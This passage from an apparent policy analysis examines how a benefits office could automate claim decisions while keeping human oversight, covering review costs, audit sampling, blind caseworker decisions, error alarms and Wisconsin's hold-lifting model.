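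Claimants should also know which route their claim took. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports that visa applicants who were refused or kept waiting often couldn't tell whether automated sorting had affected their case. If the benefits office pays clearly eligible claims within a day but takes six weeks over all others, its software will harm some people through delay, even though it refuses no one.

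### What human refusals cost

Quick reviews would leave 90 of the 120 wrongful refusals in place. Suppose caseworkers instead review the original documents for half an hour on each of the 3,000 claims, with their usual error rate of 8 percent. If their mistakes are independent of the software's, they will grant about 110 of the 120 claims the software would have wrongly refused. They will also wrongly grant about 230 claims the software would have rightly refused.

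This prevents about 96,000 euros of harm on balance. At the 5 euros assumed earlier for a three-minute review, an hour of work costs 100 euros, so the decisions cost 150,000 euros. That is 54,000 euros more than the harm prevented, or 18 euros for each possible refusal. At these prices, fewer errors alone don't justify the slower decisions. The office must also value having a caseworker who can give reasons and trained staff who can take over if the software fails. That seems worth 18 euros when someone's home may depend on the answer, but an office that decides parking permits could reasonably disagree.

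The table shows the full monthly workload. Before the software grants anything, the office sets aside 500 claims at random for staff to decide without the software's help. Of the remaining 9,500, the software can settle about 6,000 as clear grants.

| Work that people still do | Hours a month |
|---|---|
| Decide 2,850 possible refusals | 1,425 |
| Decide about 665 other claims from people with irregular earnings | 330 |
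| Talk to up to 3,000 claimants for half an hour before refusing them | 1,500 |
| Decide 500 random claims without seeing the software's output | 250 |
| Investigate about 57 disagreements on those claims, at four hours each | 230 |
| Investigate 25 claims on which staff and software agreed | 100 |
| **Total** | **3,835** |

The office now spends 5,000 hours, so the more cautious plan saves 1,165, or 23 percent, before subtracting time spent on appeals. If software also made the refusals and decided the irregular earners' claims, with the same conversations and audits, the office would save 2,920 hours. The more cautious plan gives up 60 percent of that saving. Still, it includes 1,500 hours of conversations that claimants don't get today, and a claimant who hears about a wrong wage record before the refusal can correct it before losing any money.

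### How many claims to audit

An auditor can find no errors in a random sample of claims even when other claims contain some. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n random claims contain no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives the highest error rate consistent with a clean sample at 95 percent confidence, which is roughly 3/n when p is small.

So if 300 random claims contain no error, the error rate is below about 1 percent. The same rule gives the earlier figure of 3,000 clean claims for a rate below 0.1 percent. One mistake among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6 percent. The calculation assumes that the auditor picks claims at random and recognises every error. An auditor who only glances at each file will miss some.

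Software that gets 4 percent of claims wrong can't realistically pass a test that requires 300 claims without an error, since the auditor would expect to find 12. But the office can use the same test to check for mistakes that staff and software both make, which are harder to notice. Investigating 25 claims a month on which staff and software agree gives 300 a year. If none contains an error, shared mistakes affect less than about 1 percent of those claims.

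### Deciding claims without the machine

Caseworkers would decide the 500 random claims before seeing the software's answers. An investigator who didn't know which answer came from the software would settle any disagreement, and the office would pay the claimant in the meantime. The EDPS describes such independent parallel judgment as one form of the "four-eyes principle".

These claims need their own queue. If the office mixed them with the possible refusals, caseworkers would learn that the software hadn't granted most of the claims on their desk. Staff should also take turns at this queue, because someone who sees only doubtful claims may start to think that most claimants don't qualify.

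One month of these blind decisions would usually show whether the software makes fewer mistakes than the caseworkers. If their mistakes are independent, investigators would find about 18 claims that only the software got wrong and 38 that only the caseworkers got wrong. If the two were equally accurate, a split this uneven would occur by chance in only about one month in a hundred. But only about 50 of the 500 claims would come from people with irregular earnings, which is too few to compare the two on that group, so the office should draw extra claims from it.

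Making blind decisions also keeps caseworkers' skills in use and gives them feedback they otherwise rarely get. They may find it less tedious than checking, too. In workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), small groups of experts had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 student answers. Many went through the answers one by one and found this ineffective and frustrating. They wanted to contribute something of their own. The workshops didn't measure how many errors people caught, so they support only the claim that blind decisions make the work better for the people doing it.

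If the software failed completely, the staff in this plan could drop their other tasks and decide about 7,700 claims a month by hand. The office should test this by switching the software off for a working day. About 500 claims would arrive, and staff should be able to decide nearly 400 of them. The Canadian law firm Osler notes that Canada's federal rules can require backup systems for automated decisions, depending on how much harm a system could do, and this test would show whether such a backup works. The office's contract should also let it return to an earlier version of the software if an update performs badly, as an American government memo cited by Ho and colleagues recommends.

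### Setting the alarm

At an error rate of 4 percent, the office should expect about 20 software errors in each month's 500 blind claims. The number will vary by chance, so the office needs a threshold above which a manager must act. The table shows how often the number of errors would exceed each of two possible thresholds.

| True error rate | Expected errors in 500 claims | Alarm at 29 errors | Alarm at 26 errors |
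|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (no change) | 20 | 3% of months | 11% of months |
| 5% | 25 | 23% | 45% |
| 6% | 30 | 60% | 80% |
| 8% | 40 | over 95% | over 99% |

An alarm threshold of 29 would cause a false alarm about once every two and a half years. A threshold of 26 would catch a rise to 6 percent sooner, but it would also cause more than one false alarm a year, and managers might start to ignore the alarm. These figures assume that investigators find every software error. If caseworkers make the same mistake on 8 percent of the claims the software gets wrong, nobody will notice those errors, and the office should lower the threshold from 29 to 27 to keep about the same protection.

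If the error rate rose from 4 to 6 percent, the software would make 200 more wrong decisions each month. With a 60 percent chance of an alarm every month, the office would wait 1.7 months on average for one, during which the software would make about 330 extra mistakes. In one case out of six, the alarm would still not have gone off after two months. Settling the disagreements also takes time, and a two-week delay would add another 100 mistakes.

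If the software could refuse claims by itself, it could wrongly leave 330 households without rent money. Under the rule for grants, a caseworker would decide each wrongly doubted claim and would probably grant most of them. The extra mistakes would mainly be overpayments, which cost the public money but don't put anyone out of their home. A check that detects errors slowly is therefore acceptable for grants but a poor safeguard for refusals. More generally, the EDPS points out that sampling finds errors only after they have taken effect and doesn't help people whose cases aren't sampled.

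The alarm also often fails to detect harm to a small group. Suppose an update makes the software mishandle the claims of all 100 carers who apply each month. The overall error rate rises only to about 5 percent, and the alarm goes off in fewer than one month in four. The office would need larger samples from groups like this, along with the daily counts of refusals suggested earlier.

### A fast system that fails the conditions

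Wisconsin's unemployment department had a rule much like the one for grants and a large efficiency gain, but it still didn't meet the conditions. In November 2020 it had 98,915 "holds" waiting for review. A hold stops a claim until staff settle a doubt about whether the person qualifies. A contractor working with Google trained a model on 2.9 million past holds to predict which ones staff would lift. Ho and colleagues report that the model cleared the backlog in a month and cut response times to two or three working days. Officials said the model denied nobody benefits.

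The Wisconsin Legislative Audit Bureau (2021) found that the department had used the model to lift 169,257 holds by June 2021. The department projected weekly error rates of 5.5 to 26.8 percent but set no limit above which managers would refuse to go ahead. In one week of December it lifted 45,913 holds with a projected error rate of about 23 percent, which implies more than 10,000 mistakes. Not every lifted hold led to a payment, but the auditors thought it likely that some ineligible people got money. State law barred the department from reclaiming overpayments it had caused, so these errors didn't leave claimants in debt.

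The department tested the model before using it but didn't check a sample of the holds it later lifted. It argued that only a change in law or a major change to its systems would require retraining. It also said that newer data would include the model's own decisions, so a retrained model would partly learn from itself. The auditors replied that they had asked for monitoring, not retraining. Still, the department's concern about newer data is valid, and it is a strong argument for blind decisions, which would have provided new human judgments that the model hadn't influenced.

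Nobody knows whether the model did worse than people. Federal quality reviews found problems in 29 to 33 percent of decisions, but those included faults such as inadequate explanations, so the figures aren't comparable. The department could have investigated 300 lifted holds from that December week. If it had found about 69 errors, it could have estimated the true rate at roughly 18 to 28 percent. At four hours each, the investigations would have taken 1,200 hours, less than one hour for each of the 1,300 people the state had hired to deal with the backlog.

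With so many people waiting for money during a pandemic, the department may have been right to start using the model quickly. But the emergency didn't justify running it for six months without checking a sample or setting an upper limit on errors.

### Who should approve the change

Neither the manager whose budget benefits from the savings nor the supplier should be the only judge of whether the office meets the conditions. An American example from 1989 shows why an outside check is useful. The tax agency tested a program that guided its telephone staff through questions, and early results suggested that accuracy rose by 21 percent. According to Ho and colleagues, government auditors found that the agency hadn't considered whether staff used the program properly, or at all. The White House budget office then refused to fund the work until the agency did more testing.

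Canada and Finland divide the responsibility in useful ways. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a published impact assessment before a system goes into use, and an update when its functions or scope change. The Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive* makes a senior official responsible for this. Finland's parliament limited automation in 2023 to decisions that need no individual consideration, as Varma's *Automated decision-making* explains. Agencies then publish their own decisions to automate. The KEHA Centre's decision names the head of unit who proposed the change and the director who approved it. Nobody can appeal against the decision to automate, so any challenge to the evidence has to come earlier.

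The benefits office could combine these arrangements. An independent auditor would check the measurements, the head of the office would sign off on the system and be accountable for it, and the elected council would approve the policy in public, much as Green proposes. A new benefit rule or a major software update would require fresh evidence before automatic grants resumed.

The council has to make a value judgment. Quick review of refusals prevents 30 wrongful refusals but causes 58 wrongful grants, so it reduces harm only if a wrongful refusal is at least about twice as bad as a wrongful grant. In the earlier figures, it is five times as bad. Voters and their representatives are entitled to set that ratio and to decide how many hours a hearing is worth.

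A majority vote can't establish that the software is accurate if nobody has measured its error rate, and it can't restore skills that caseworkers have lost. A council could abolish the appeal, but the majority would be accepting a risk that falls mostly on others, because the people who would suffer are a small share of claimants and a much smaller share of voters.

Individual consent has similar limits. In *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025), a study of an AI assistant for American food benefits, some participants preferred human caseworkers to decide who qualifies, although they had no evidence that people were more accurate. Others thought AI would be more consistent. Such preferences are a reason to offer a choice but poor evidence of which option makes fewer mistakes.

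A claimant can reasonably give up something that protects only them, such as the half-hour conversation. Scotland lets parents opt out of some automatic payments and apply by hand instead. But someone whose rent is due may agree to any system that promises a quick answer. Claimants also can't agree on behalf of later claimants, who will need accurate decisions and, if the software fails, caseworkers who still know how to make them.
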